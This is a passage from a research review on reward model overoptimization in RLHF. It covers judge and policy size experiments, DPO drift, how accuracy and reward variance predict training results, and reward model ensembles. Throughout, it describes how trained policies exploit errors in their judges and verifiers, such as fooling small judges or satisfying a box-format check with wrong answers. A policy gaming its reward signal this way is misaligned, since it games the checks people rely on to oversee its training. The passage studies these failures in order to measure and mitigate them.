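The three Qwen2.5 judges and two policies also make a complete grid of six combinations, which is enough to estimate both slopes. If O is the fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150, a least-squares fit of the equation to Wang's six averages gives $b_r \approx -0.83$ and $b_p \approx -0.09$. By this fit, a tenfold larger judge would lower the fooled fraction by about 0.83, while a tenfold larger policy would lower it by only about 0.09. Under the ratio hypothesis, $b_p$ would be about +0.83. Almost every answer fooled the smallest judge, which leaves little room for a difference between policies, but dropping that judge barely changes the estimates.

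Wang draws a more cautious conclusion from all twelve combinations of policy and judge, which include other model families. The later fooled fraction has a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC and −0.30 with the gap, but the uncertainty range for the difference between these correlations reaches zero. For any one policy, the gap is the judge's log-odds minus a constant, so AUC and the gap can give different rankings only when the policy changes. With only two policies, the two measures are hard to separate.

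Nearly all these judges were at least as large as the policy, whereas the ratio hypothesis is most worrying when the policy is the stronger of the two. Wang added one run with a 0.6-billion-parameter judge and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The policy reached the threshold in 18 steps, about the same as the 17 it took with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. But the small judge came from a newer model family and solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so Wang's experiments still don't test a policy clearly more capable than its judge.

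### Larger judges and larger policies in creative writing

Raychev and colleagues varied the sizes of both the reward model and the policy in a short-story writing task, using trained reward models from the Qwen3 family. They first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, each pair written for the same prompt, to pick the story with more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used this model as the gold judge, and trained proxy judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on its labels for other stories.

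They trained two kinds of judge at each size. An answer-only judge gives its verdict immediately, while a reasoning judge writes out its reasoning first. Both are generative reward models that compare two stories instead of scoring each one.

Such verdicts suit direct preference optimization (DPO). For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, it minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

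Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference policy, and β controls how strongly training holds the policy near it. This β is unrelated to the coefficient in the gold reward formulas. The loss falls when the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference, rises more than that of the rejected one. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons. Online DPO samples two new responses from the current policy for each prompt and uses the judge to pick the better one, so the policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as in RLHF. To reduce the effect of presentation order, Raychev and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders and dropped pairs on which its two verdicts cancelled out.

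The policies had 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The experiment paired the 4-billion-parameter policy with every judge, and the 4-billion-parameter judge with every policy. With two kinds of judge, these eight size combinations gave sixteen runs. The researchers saved stories from the policy every 10 steps for about 460 steps, and later used the gold judge's comparisons to rate them on the Elo scale from chess. On that scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 of winning a comparison.

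These are the six best runs:

| Judge | Policy | Kind of judge | Average of five best ratings | Step of highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 8B | Answer-only | 1645 | 450 |
| 14B | 4B | Answer-only | 1630 | 430 |
| 8B | 4B | Answer-only | 1513 | 460 |
| 8B | 4B | Reasoning | 1488 | 460 |
| 4B | 4B | Answer-only | 1467 | 420 |
| 14B | 4B | Reasoning | 1437 | 440 |

Larger answer-only judges produced better policies, even when the judges were already larger than the policy. Reasoning judges also kept improving past the policy's size, but the 14-billion-parameter judge did slightly worse than the 8-billion-parameter one. So a reward model the same size as its policy can still benefit from being larger. This is consistent with both hypotheses, because enlarging the judge increases both its absolute size and its size relative to the policy.

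### The best evidence for the ratio hypothesis

The runs with reasoning judges contain the clearest hint that relative size matters. With the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold ratings of the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy near step 130. At least the 4-billion-parameter run shows real overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. (These ratings come from a separate comparison, so they aren't on the same scale as the table.)

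Under the ratio hypothesis, if doubling the policy's size moves the peak from step 320 to step 130, doubling the judge's size should delay it by the same factor, to about step 790. The run with the 8-billion-parameter judge had its highest rating at step 460, where the recorded ratings end. Its peak could have come at step 500 or much later, so the runs were too short to test the prediction.

A peak at an earlier step is also not necessarily a peak at a shorter KL distance. The 8-billion-parameter policy might have moved faster, although the larger policy moved more slowly in Gao and colleagues' experiments. We can't tell from the KL records of the creative-writing runs, because Raychev and colleagues could not fully reconstruct how the records had been processed. Each combination also had only one run, and the ratings were noisy. The rating of one policy, trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning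 judge, went from 414 to 542 in ten steps. Noise of that size could shift a peak considerably, though probably not enough to explain the whole difference between steps 130 and 320.

The answer-only judges show no such pattern. In the four answer-only runs in the table, including the one with the 8-billion-parameter policy, the highest rating came at step 420 or later. These policies may not have overoptimized yet, so we can infer little from these runs about when larger policies would start to overoptimize.

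### Why the fitted gains don't decide the question

Raychev and colleagues summarized the sixteen runs with an equation much like the one above, except that it predicts quality, measured by the average of each run's five best gold ratings. It gives these gains in Elo points:

| Kind of judge | Gain from doubling the policy | Gain from doubling the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 176 | 136 |
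| Reasoning | 119 | 116 |

A gain of 136 points means winning about 69% of comparisons. The equation accounts for 95% of the variation in the ratings, but it has six coefficients fitted to only sixteen runs.

A larger policy writes better stories to begin with, so the positive effect of policy size is not necessarily evidence against the ratio hypothesis. Peak quality reflects both this advantage and any loss to overoptimization. If only absolute size matters, the larger policy's ability could account for all 176 points. If the ratio matters, greater ability might add 312 points while the worse ratio subtracts 136. The fit gives only the total, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Measuring each policy's gain from its starting point would help, but larger policies may also have less room to improve.

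Another difficulty is that the experiment varied judge size at only one policy size, and policy size at only one judge size. This is enough to estimate both slopes if policy size has the same effect at every judge size, but not to check whether it does. For example, a larger policy might do harm only when its judge is very small, but the experiment didn't include the combination most likely to reveal this, an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 0.6-billion-parameter judge.

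The trade-off between policy size and judge size depends on the kind of judge. With answer-only judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge did better than a 4-billion-parameter policy and an 8-billion-parameter judge, by 1645 to 1513. With reasoning judges, the smaller policy and larger judge did better, by 1488 to 1402. A single value of $-b_p/b_r$ may therefore not apply to all reward models.

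The kind of judge also mattered. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold labels more often than answer-only judges at every size, but answer-only judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight combinations. The two kinds had different training methods, so the written reasoning may not explain these differences. In a separate test, a reasoning judge saved after 250 training steps trained a better policy than the same judge saved after 300 steps, even though it was less accurate (79.2% versus 82.3%).

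There is some reason to doubt the gold ratings. In the best-rated outputs of one 4-billion-parameter policy trained with an answer-only judge of the same size, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. A different judge with 235 billion parameters compared 80 pairs of stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge and preferred the answer-only side 42 times, close to even. The gold judge was itself an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may share preferences with the answer-only proxies.

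### Scaling the reward model and the policy together

If only the ratio of reward model size to policy size matters, enlarging both models at a constant ratio should not change overoptimization.

In the oldest experiment of this kind, reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one series, they trained every policy against the same 52-billion-parameter reward model, so the ratio of reward model size to policy size ranged from 4,000:1 to 1:1. In the other, they trained each policy against a reward model of its own size. They then scored all the policies with test reward models, fitted to the half of the preference data that the training reward models had not used.

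The series with matched sizes counts against the hypothesis that only the ratio matters, because the pairs did not all do equally well even though the ratio was always 1:1. Training against the smaller reward models eventually gave poor results, as scored by the 52-billion-parameter test model. The same small policies did better when trained against the 52-billion-parameter reward model, but this comparison holds the policy fixed, so on its own it shows only that larger reward models help.

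In the series with a single reward model, reward rose roughly linearly with d, and the lines for different policy sizes were roughly parallel. A larger policy started with a higher reward but gained about as much as a smaller one over the same distance. Bai and colleagues suggest using a small policy's training run to predict how a larger policy will do. The parallel lines are consistent with a $b_p$ near zero, at least early in training and for reward models no smaller than the policy.

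Several features of the experiment weaken these conclusions:

- Nearly all the preference data came from 52-billion-parameter models, so a small policy's responses looked unfamiliar to every reward model. Small policies also trained less stably, and some runs ended early. Poor results at the small end may partly reflect these problems.
- The test reward models learned from the same kind of data as the training ones and may share their errors. The divergence between the two scores could then understate overoptimization.
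- Responses in these runs were at most 32 tokens long, which left little room for exploiting a preference for length.

Bai and colleagues also argue that larger reward models are more robust, citing the steeper rise in these models' scores as the policies improved. The steeper rise shows that larger reward models separate good policies from bad ones more sharply, but it is not direct evidence that they stay more accurate when a policy trains against them.

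### When the policy is its own reward model

Direct alignment methods such as ordinary DPO keep the ratio at exactly 1, because they have no separate reward model. The trained policy defines an implicit reward for any response:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

DPO fits its implicit reward to preference comparisons with the same kind of loss that an ordinary reward model uses. The same network is also the policy, so enlarging it enlarges both the reward model and the policy. Rafailov and colleagues found that larger Pythia models overoptimized less, as the absolute-size hypothesis predicts. They saw the same trend with IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. Under IPO, the largest model showed little or no overoptimization.

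One reason for the trend may be that small models rely on simpler cues. When Rafailov and colleagues used response length to predict the implicit reward, length explained much more of the variation in that reward for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. This looks like a weakness in judging responses, which would make it an effect of reward model size, but the same network is also the policy that writes them.

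Overoptimization may also arise differently in DPO. Unlike RLHF, ordinary DPO never scores new responses during training. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain two comparisons, one won by A over B and the other by B over A. The loss depends only on how the policy treats A relative to B. Giving A and B half the probability each minimizes the loss, but so does giving almost all of it to C, which was never compared, and splitting the rest equally between A and B. A policy can therefore drift towards bad responses without exploiting any error in a separate reward model. A larger network might resist this drift for reasons that would not apply to RLHF.

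*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists Gao and colleagues' policy result as flat with scale and Rafailov and colleagues' result as improving with scale, and notes that most such comparisons cover only two to five sizes within one model family. The two results are compatible if the reward model's absolute size matters. Enlarging only the policy would then change nothing, and enlarging both models would help because the reward model is larger. If the reward model's size relative to the policy mattered instead, overoptimization would increase with policy size in Gao and colleagues' comparison and show no trend under direct alignment.

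### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would combine every reward model size with every policy size. For example, each could be tested at 0.5, 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters, giving sixteen combinations with ratios from 1:64 to 64:1. Four of these would have a 1:1 ratio at different absolute sizes. The corners of the grid would also show whether policy size has a different effect when the reward model is very small, which the cross-shaped design could not show.

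Such a grid would give much more precise estimates than the existing evidence from trained reward models. Let s be the standard deviation of O between repeated runs. The standard error of $b_p$ would be 0.37s with one run per combination and 0.21s with three. In the two-by-two grid of Gao and colleagues, it is 1.43s with one run per combination. The values of $b_p$ under the two hypotheses differ by the size of $b_r$, so three runs per combination should be enough to distinguish the hypotheses if a tenfold larger reward model changes O by at least s.

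The experiment should train each reward model on the same number of comparisons between responses from the policy it will train, so that policy size does not also change how closely the responses resemble the reward model's training data. The gold reward model should be larger than all the policies and come from a different model family. Each run should continue past the peak in gold reward, with KL distance recorded throughout. The experiment should report the KL distance at the peak, the gap between proxy and gold reward, and the gain in gold reward, because a larger policy could affect each of these differently.

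Researchers could start with best-of-n sampling, which takes less compute because it requires no policy training. They could draw one set of responses from each of the four policies and have every reward model rank those same responses. This would show whether small reward models rank the larger policies' responses poorly.

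## Is size a good guide to how well a reward model trains a policy?

Size is a fair guide when two reward models share a model family, training data and training method. Published reward models differ in all of these, and size predicts very little across them. Accuracy on held-out comparisons predicts more, but it is a poor measure of how a reward model scores rare responses, or of how far apart it scores the responses that a particular policy tends to produce.

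### What parameter count stands for

A larger reward model usually ranks held-out comparisons more accurately. It also starts from a language model that learned more in pretraining, and its scores may stay reliable on a wider range of unfamiliar responses. When Gao and colleagues compared proxy reward models of different sizes, the models shared an architecture and a set of labels, so these advantages probably grew together, and parameter count could serve as a measure of any of them.

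Size does not reliably predict how well published reward models score on benchmarks. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 100 of them, mostly on picking the one good response out of four. The group's own 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 76.1, only 3.3 points more than its 8-billion-parameter version. Two 8-billion-parameter models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Llama 3.1 and the other on Qwen3, scored 84.1 and 78.4, so the choice of base model made more difference than the nearly ninefold increase in size.

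### Nine reward models, one policy

Benchmark scores don't show what happens in training. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with nine public reward models. The policy first wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they took its top-scoring response to each prompt as the preferred one and a random response from its ranking as the rejected one. They then trained a separate copy of the policy on each reward model's pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models and vote, cast 12,190 votes on the trained policies' answers.

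| Reward model | Size | Arena score of the policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene | 70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene | 8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2 | 7B | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| OffsetBias | 8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM | 8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (before DPO) | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork (Llama) | 8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork (Gemma) | 27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
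| InternLM2 | 20B | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4 | 340B | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

The largest reward model produced the lowest-rated policy, which was no better than the policy before training. The rank correlation between reward model size and Arena score is −0.42, but with only nine models that isn't distinguishable from zero. In the Athene family, the larger reward model produced a slightly higher-rated policy, but the difference was less than the margin of error. In the InternLM2 family, the smaller reward model's policy scored 31 points higher than the larger one's, which means it would win about 54% of votes between the two.

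This is consistent with the size sweep. DPO trained the policies on a fixed set of responses from the initial policy, so they had little chance to exploit a reward model's errors on new kinds of responses. In the curves Gao and colleagues fitted to their reinforcement learning runs, reward model size also hardly mattered early in training. Frick and colleagues' experiment mainly tests how well a reward model labels ordinary responses, and training data and method seem to matter more than size for that.

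### How well does held-out accuracy predict the outcome?

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) held reward model size constant. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, and measured the gain in gold reward from optimizing a proxy as a fraction of the gain from optimizing the gold model directly.

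In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) instead used 13 public reward models and trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters against each one, using RLOO, a less computationally demanding alternative to PPO. The table also includes the results of Frick and colleagues. RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, uses pairs of responses.

| Study | Training method | Where accuracy was measured | Correlation with outcome |
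|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-n | RewardBench | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO | RewardBench | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | RewardBench | Negative |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | Their own benchmark | 0.77 |
| Shang and colleagues | RLOO | The policy's training prompts | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of reward models. Wen and colleagues deliberately damaged theirs to different degrees, which spread out their accuracy. Frick and colleagues picked theirs from the top of RewardBench, and a narrow range of accuracy weakens any correlation. Accuracy seems useful for telling bad reward models from good ones, but much less useful for choosing between good ones.

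How well an accuracy test predicts overoptimization also depends on which solutions it compares. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tried 16 test designs on 14 reward models, using math problems. It measured each model's overoptimization as the area between the proxy and gold curves up to best-of-1,024, divided by the area under the gold curve. Accuracy on a test that paired a human-written solution with a wrong one from GPT-4, as RewardBench does, explained only 3% of the variation in this measure. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could pass on style alone. Accuracy on a test with three correct and three incorrect solutions from a variety of models explained 94%. That figure is probably optimistic, since it is the best result from 16 designs on only 14 reward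 models. The designs that best predicted overoptimization were not the best at predicting results after PPO.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5 policy against reward models saved at different points in training. But the separate reward models they used to judge the policies were only 70% to 78% accurate, about as accurate as the best ones used for training, so the paradox could come from errors in the evaluation. Raychev and colleagues offer better support for the claim, since their reasoning judges were more accurate than answer-only judges but mostly trained worse policies.

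### Why equal accuracy doesn't mean equal overoptimization

If a proxy's errors were just independent, normally distributed noise, accuracy would be enough. With ρ again standing for the correlation between proxy and gold scores, the chance that the proxy ranks a random pair of responses correctly would be

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

and ρ² is the share of each point of proxy reward that is real. At 75% accuracy half of each point is real, and at 90% accuracy about 90% is. Wen and colleagues compared their best-of-n results with this relationship and found clear exceptions. With one gold reward model, gold reward hardly fell for any proxy. With another, it fell for nearly all of them, including proxies of similar accuracy. This also weakens Gao and colleagues' suggestion that equal validation loss means equal robustness.

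Errors on rare, high-scoring responses are one likely reason. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) points out that ideal optimization with a KL penalty of strength β weights a response with reward $r$ by $e^{r/\beta}$, so errors count exponentially more where the reward is high.

Suppose a reward model correctly scores every response 0, except for one bad kind that it wrongly scores 1. If the initial policy writes that kind once in 1,000 times, only 0.2% of sampled pairs contain one, so the error barely lowers the reward model's accuracy. But with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, optimization multiplies the odds of the bad kind by 22,000. The optimized policy writes it 96% of the time, at a KL distance of only 6.4 nats from the initial policy.

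Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy, that reward model errors on improbable responses barely affect training over a limited period. The probability below which this holds shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so an error that is harmless in a short run can dominate a long one. If larger reward models make fewer such errors, this would help explain why reward model size mattered more as Gao and colleagues' runs went on.

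More parameters may not fix every error of this kind. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) find in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss generalize poorly to unseen inputs. They attribute this mainly to excessive variation in the magnitude of the models' internal representations, which depends at least partly on how developers train the models.

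### A perfect ranking can give a weak gradient

Reinforcement learning updates depend on how far each response's score is from the policy's average score. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, the updates are tiny, even if it ranks the responses perfectly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this spread with reward variance, which is the variance of the proxy score over the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that, as reward variance shrinks, the time needed to raise gold reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance a thousandfold makes this lower bound ten times larger.

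Here is an invented example with two reward models and two policies. Probabilities shown as 0% are merely very small.

| Response | Gold reward | Reward model A | Reward model B | Strong policy | Weak policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Poor | 0 | 0.98 | 0.2 | 40% | 50% |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 40% | 0% |
| Good | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 20% | 0% |

Reward model A ranks all four responses correctly, while B puts the poor response above the fair one. Both use the whole range from 0 to 1, so the difference isn't just a matter of units. For a policy with one adjustable parameter per response, a small gradient step of size η changes average gold reward by about

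$$\Delta G \approx \eta\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)\big(G(y)-\bar G\big)$$

where the bars mark averages under the policy. For the strong policy this comes to 0.0008η with reward model A and 0.020η with B. The less accurate reward model improves the policy about 25 times faster, because A spends almost all of its range on separating gibberish from everything else.

Razin and colleagues tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. They also trained the policy directly on the gold reward. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and an overall accuracy measure had the highest correlation,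 at 0.94. The negative correlation is largely due to the compressed reward model, which they built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, so it shouldn't be read as evidence that accuracy is harmful.

For the first couple of passes, training on some proxies even raised gold reward more than training on the gold reward did. Over longer training, though, gold reward levelled off sooner with the proxies and could fall. The more accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL distance. Reward variance therefore mainly affects training speed, and a reward model that trains the policy slowly may still lead to less overoptimization. The effect also depends on the method. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there, however close together its scores are.

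Some reward model errors can speed up training. Shang and colleagues prove that underrating a mediocre response can help if the policy produces it much more often than the best one, because the policy might otherwise get stuck on the mediocre response for a long time.

Some measures of accuracy take the distance between scores into account. *RoboReward* (2026) measures accuracy by the average error in the score, so a reward model that compressed the true scores would do badly on this measure. The paper finds a strong positive correlation between reward accuracy and reinforcement learning results in simulated robot tasks.

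Reward variance can also be low because the policy's answers hardly differ in quality. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) sampled eight answers to each question, and in 57% of these groups the answers were all correct or all incorrect. A better reward model could add almost nothing to training on those questions.

### The best reward model can change with the policy

In the example above, the weak policy needs to learn to stop writing gibberish. Reward model A gives this policy a gain of 0.12η and B gives 0.025η, so A now improves it about five times faster. Both reward models are unchanged, and the two policies could have the same number of parameters.

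Razin and colleagues saw the same kind of reversal with four public reward models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The reward model that raised gold reward the most differed between Pythia and Llama policies. High variance wasn't sufficient either. One 2-billion-parameter reward model had the highest variance for every policy and raised proxy reward the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gold gains.

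Model lineage also matters. Malik and colleagues report that performance after PPO can drop significantly when the reward model and the policy come from different lineages, even if the reward model scores well on their benchmark. An equation based only on the two models' sizes, or their ratio, can't account for this, because it would predict the same result for two equally large policies that in practice need different reward models.

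### Why measured quality can fall as the policy improves

Testing a reward model on the current policy's responses seems like a sensible precaution, but the result can be misleading. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, study tasks with more than one requirement and a separate verifier for each. For example, a math answer may have to be correct and also appear in a box, and one verifier checks only for the box. Suppose a developer tests that verifier by its AUC for telling fully successful responses from failed ones. If q is the share of failures that do have a box, then

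$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

$A_{\text{own}}$ measures how well the verifier separates successes from answers without a box, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ measures how well it separates successes from boxed but wrong answers. A perfect box verifier has $A_{\text{own}} = 1$ and $A_{\text{cross}} = 1/2$, so its AUC is 1 − q/2. As the policy learns to use the box, q approaches 1 and the AUC falls towards chance, even though the verifier still detects boxes perfectly.

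In their GSM8K experiment, training raised the share of successful answers from 30% to 65% and the share with a box from 42% to 98%. The verifier's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, while $A_{\text{own}}$ stayed above 0.99.

Retraining the verifier in response can make it much worse. In another experiment, language models designed heart-signal processing pipelines that had to meet limits on time and memory. Cieślak and Łubiński took verifiers that perfectly predicted whether the original policy's designs met those limits, and retrained them on the improved policy's designs, labelled by overall success. When tested again on the original policy's designs, their AUC for predicting whether the limits were met fell from 1.00 to about 0.9 for small neural networks and to between 0.52 and 0.57 for decision-tree models. Labelling the new designs only by whether they met the limits, and mixing in old designs,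 kept the AUC at 1.00. This is consistent with iterated RLHF, where reward models trained on labels from all rounds did best. However, Cieślak and Łubiński did not retrain any verifier as large as a language model.

The same arithmetic could make a reward model look too weak for a larger policy simply because that policy no longer makes the mistakes the reward model detects well. A fall in measured accuracy alone therefore does not show that a developer needs a larger reward model.

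### When a larger reward model is not a better one

For a long reinforcement learning run, the larger of two reward models from the same family, trained on the same data, is the sensible default. A larger reward model can be the worse choice if it learned from poorer labels, belongs to a different model family than the policy, or gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes. The last problem is most serious in a short run, which may end before the policy has improved much.

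Developers can check for some of this before training by using an accuracy measure from Shang and colleagues that takes the policy into account. It doesn't count a ranking error when the wrongly favoured response still scores below the policy's average, because training generally won't make such a response more likely. The measure takes a little extra computation to sample responses from the policy, but it usually predicted gains in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did. Its correlation with those gains also stayed below 0.4, however, so a trial training run is still the more reliable test.

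## How do ensembles of reward models work, and how much do they help?

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines their scores into one reward. In small-scale experiments, ensembles of four or five reward models usually raised gold reward and delayed or prevented its fall. The evidence that an ensemble can replace a larger reward model is much weaker. In the most direct comparison, an ensemble of three small reward models did worse than one large model on summarization but better on general instructions.

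### Why disagreement is a useful warning

Reward models trained on the same comparisons can still make different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, all members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which changed the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

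The members mostly agree on familiar responses, because the training data largely determine those scores. Their scores for unfamiliar responses depend more on chance. If a policy finds a kind of response that one member overrates by accident, the other members probably overrate it less, so the scores spread apart. When the researchers used PPO to train a policy on the average score of five reward models, the variance among the five scores almost tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5-fold with noisy ones.

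They compared three rules for combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ of $k$ reward models:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(r_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

The last rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The table applies the rules, with λ = 0.5, to invented scores from five reward models. The exploiting response takes advantage of a flaw in model 1.

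| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Exploiting | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Under model 1 alone, the exploiting response leads by 3 points. Averaging cuts the lead to 0.3 but doesn't reverse it, so the policy would still learn to exploit the flaw, only more slowly. Taking the minimum puts the ordinary response ahead, as does the variance penalty if λ is above about 0.16. With λ = 0.1, the exploiting response would still score higher, at 1.12 to 1.00.

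Taking the minimum of the members' scores involves no setting to tune, and one member that scores a bad response correctly is enough to stop the policy from exploiting the others. But a good response gets too low a reward if any member underrates it. The minimum and the variance penalty also need scores with a common zero point, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't provide. If one member's scores were all 5 points higher than the others', the minimum would almost never come from that member.

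### Gains over a single reward model

The main experiments used the same policy, gold reward model and three proxy sizes as the size comparison described earlier. The researchers trained five proxies of each size on comparisons for 46,000 prompts, once with exact gold labels and once with 25% of them flipped, which is about how often human annotators disagree.

With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-12,500 sampling, the ensembles improved final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Using the minimum or the variance penalty led to no overoptimization with either kind of label. Using the mean did lead to overoptimization with noisy labels, as the example above would suggest.

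Percentage gains in a reward depend on where its zero point lies, so win rates are easier to interpret. The researchers compared the gold scores of responses obtained with an ensemble and with a single reward model, prompt by prompt. These are the win rates for the variance penalty with noisy labels, where 50% would mean no difference:

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
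| 7M | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 44M | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3B | 73.8% | 63.1% |

The single-model baseline averages the results of optimizing against each of the five members alone. Some members did not lead to overoptimization under best-of-n, including the one with the highest validation loss. A developer couldn't have used validation loss to identify the robust members in advance, so an ensemble is useful partly because it reduces the risk of relying on an unlucky training run.

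Overoptimization was harder to eliminate with PPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum reward across the ensemble or penalizing variance only reduced it. Adding a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing gold reward, and the result held when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which reduced performance. Unlike early stopping, combining an ensemble with a small KL penalty let the policy keep training without losing the gold reward it had gained.

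Four members did noticeably better than three, but a fifth added little. A standard calculation shows why returns might diminish so quickly. If each member's error has variance v, and the errors of any two members have correlation c, then the error of their mean has variance

$$v\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right)$$

With c = 0.5, this is 0.67v for three members and 0.60v for five. It can't fall below 0.50v, because averaging doesn't remove errors that all the members share.

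### One formula for all three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are special cases or approximations of a single expression. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score a probability of 1/k. Now imagine an adversary who can replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays a price τ for every nat of KL divergence between them. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

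$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p) \Big\}$$

To solve this, define the distribution $Q^* = p\,e^{-r/\tau}/Z$, where $Z = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\tau}]$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The quantity in braces then equals

$$\tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \tau\log Z$$

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when Q = Q\*, so the minimum is −τ log Z. For an ensemble, this gives

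$$\tilde r = -\tau\log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-r_i/\tau}\right)$$

When τ is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything and the expression becomes the mean. As τ approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. Between these extremes, the expression can be expanded as

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\tau^2} - \cdots$$

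where μ is the mean score, σ² the variance and κ₃ the third central moment, which is positive when a few scores are unusually high. Stopping after the variance term gives the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ). This is exact if the uncertainty follows a normal distribution.

Here are both versions for the two invented responses:

| τ | λ = 1/(2τ) | Ordinary, full formula | Exploiting, full formula | Ordinary, variance penalty | Exploiting, variance penalty |
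|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.90 | −7.92 |

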